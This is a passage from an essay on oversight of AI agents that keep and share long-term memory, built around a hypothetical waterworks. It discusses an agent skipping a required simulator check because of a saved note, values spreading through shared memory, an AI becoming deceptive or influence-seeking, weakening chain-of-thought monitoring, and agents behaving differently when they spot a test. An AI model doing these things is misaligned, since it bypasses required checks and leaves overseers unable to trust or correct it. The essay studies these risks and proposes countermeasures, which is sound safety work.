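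But readable memory doesn't guarantee effective oversight. *MemAudit* (2026), which tests how much information about a user can be recovered from an agent's memory, warns that a larger and more structured store can become harder to audit without clearly working better. A different paper, also titled *MemAudit* (2026), proposes a way to find and remove suspicious memories after an agent has done harm, but cautions that the method may delete useful memories and leave some harmful ones in place.

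Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues note that current systems store memories and communicate with one another in text, which helps oversight. Future systems might instead store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep updating their weights between sessions, and developers will be tempted to build such systems if they work better. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later essay in the LessWrong series, therefore recommends research that would make the best-performing mix of methods rely more on text.

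### When agents share a memory

Suppose the waterworks has ten agents that share one store of notes. The rule about the simulator then reaches all ten as soon as one saves it. Subramani and colleagues expect such sharing to become common, because it is inefficient for each agent to learn everything separately. Coding agents working on the same task already share a file of instructions.

Until recently, one copy of a model could influence others mostly through people. Subramani and colleagues cite cases where chatbots persuaded users to post prompts online that would bring out the same character in other chats. A shared memory lets copies influence each other without a person in between. Text also has the disadvantage that files are easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in files, someone can reproduce its character elsewhere without copying the weights.

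In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen is most concerned about an AI that behaves well at first and becomes consistently deceptive through its long-term memory. He argues that a desire for lasting influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an AI a reason to shape what later copies will want. In a reply, another writer questions how likely this is. He or she expects selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if training didn't produce a desire for power, shared notes probably won't either. The writer admits this is less reassuring if the developer worked hard to suppress such desires in training and did nothing about them afterward.

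The reply is fairly persuasive about the desire for power, but not very reassuring about the simulator. That rule can spread without an ambitious agent because it saves time. Agents that follow it finish more jobs, so a system that keeps notes associated with success will keep this one. The waterworks should record which agent wrote each shared note and which agents have read it. It could also hold back new notes until the shared store has passed the comparison with an agent that has no notes.

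Subramani and colleagues also see benefits in continual learning. Readable memories let a monitor examine what an agent has come to believe over months as well as its current reasoning. If an agent makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, its developer may be able to correct it quickly and permanently. An honest agent that remembers its past actions can also explain them better. These benefits depend on whether the agent actually relies on the notes that people can read. The waterworks can check this by changing a note and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes.

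### Monitoring is becoming harder

Monitors currently depend heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this text can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. At the waterworks, the agent might write that its notes allow it to skip the simulator. The monitor would then know which note to examine without searching the other 2,699.

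This source of evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) describes the AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release. It reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are declining, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers build more intelligent systems.

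According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on saved versions of an agent's memory and on testing the agent with and without that memory. These tests work even if the agent never writes down why it skipped the simulator. They are less reliable if the agent recognizes that it is being tested, so the waterworks should build them from real past repairs and compare the results with what the agent does on the job.
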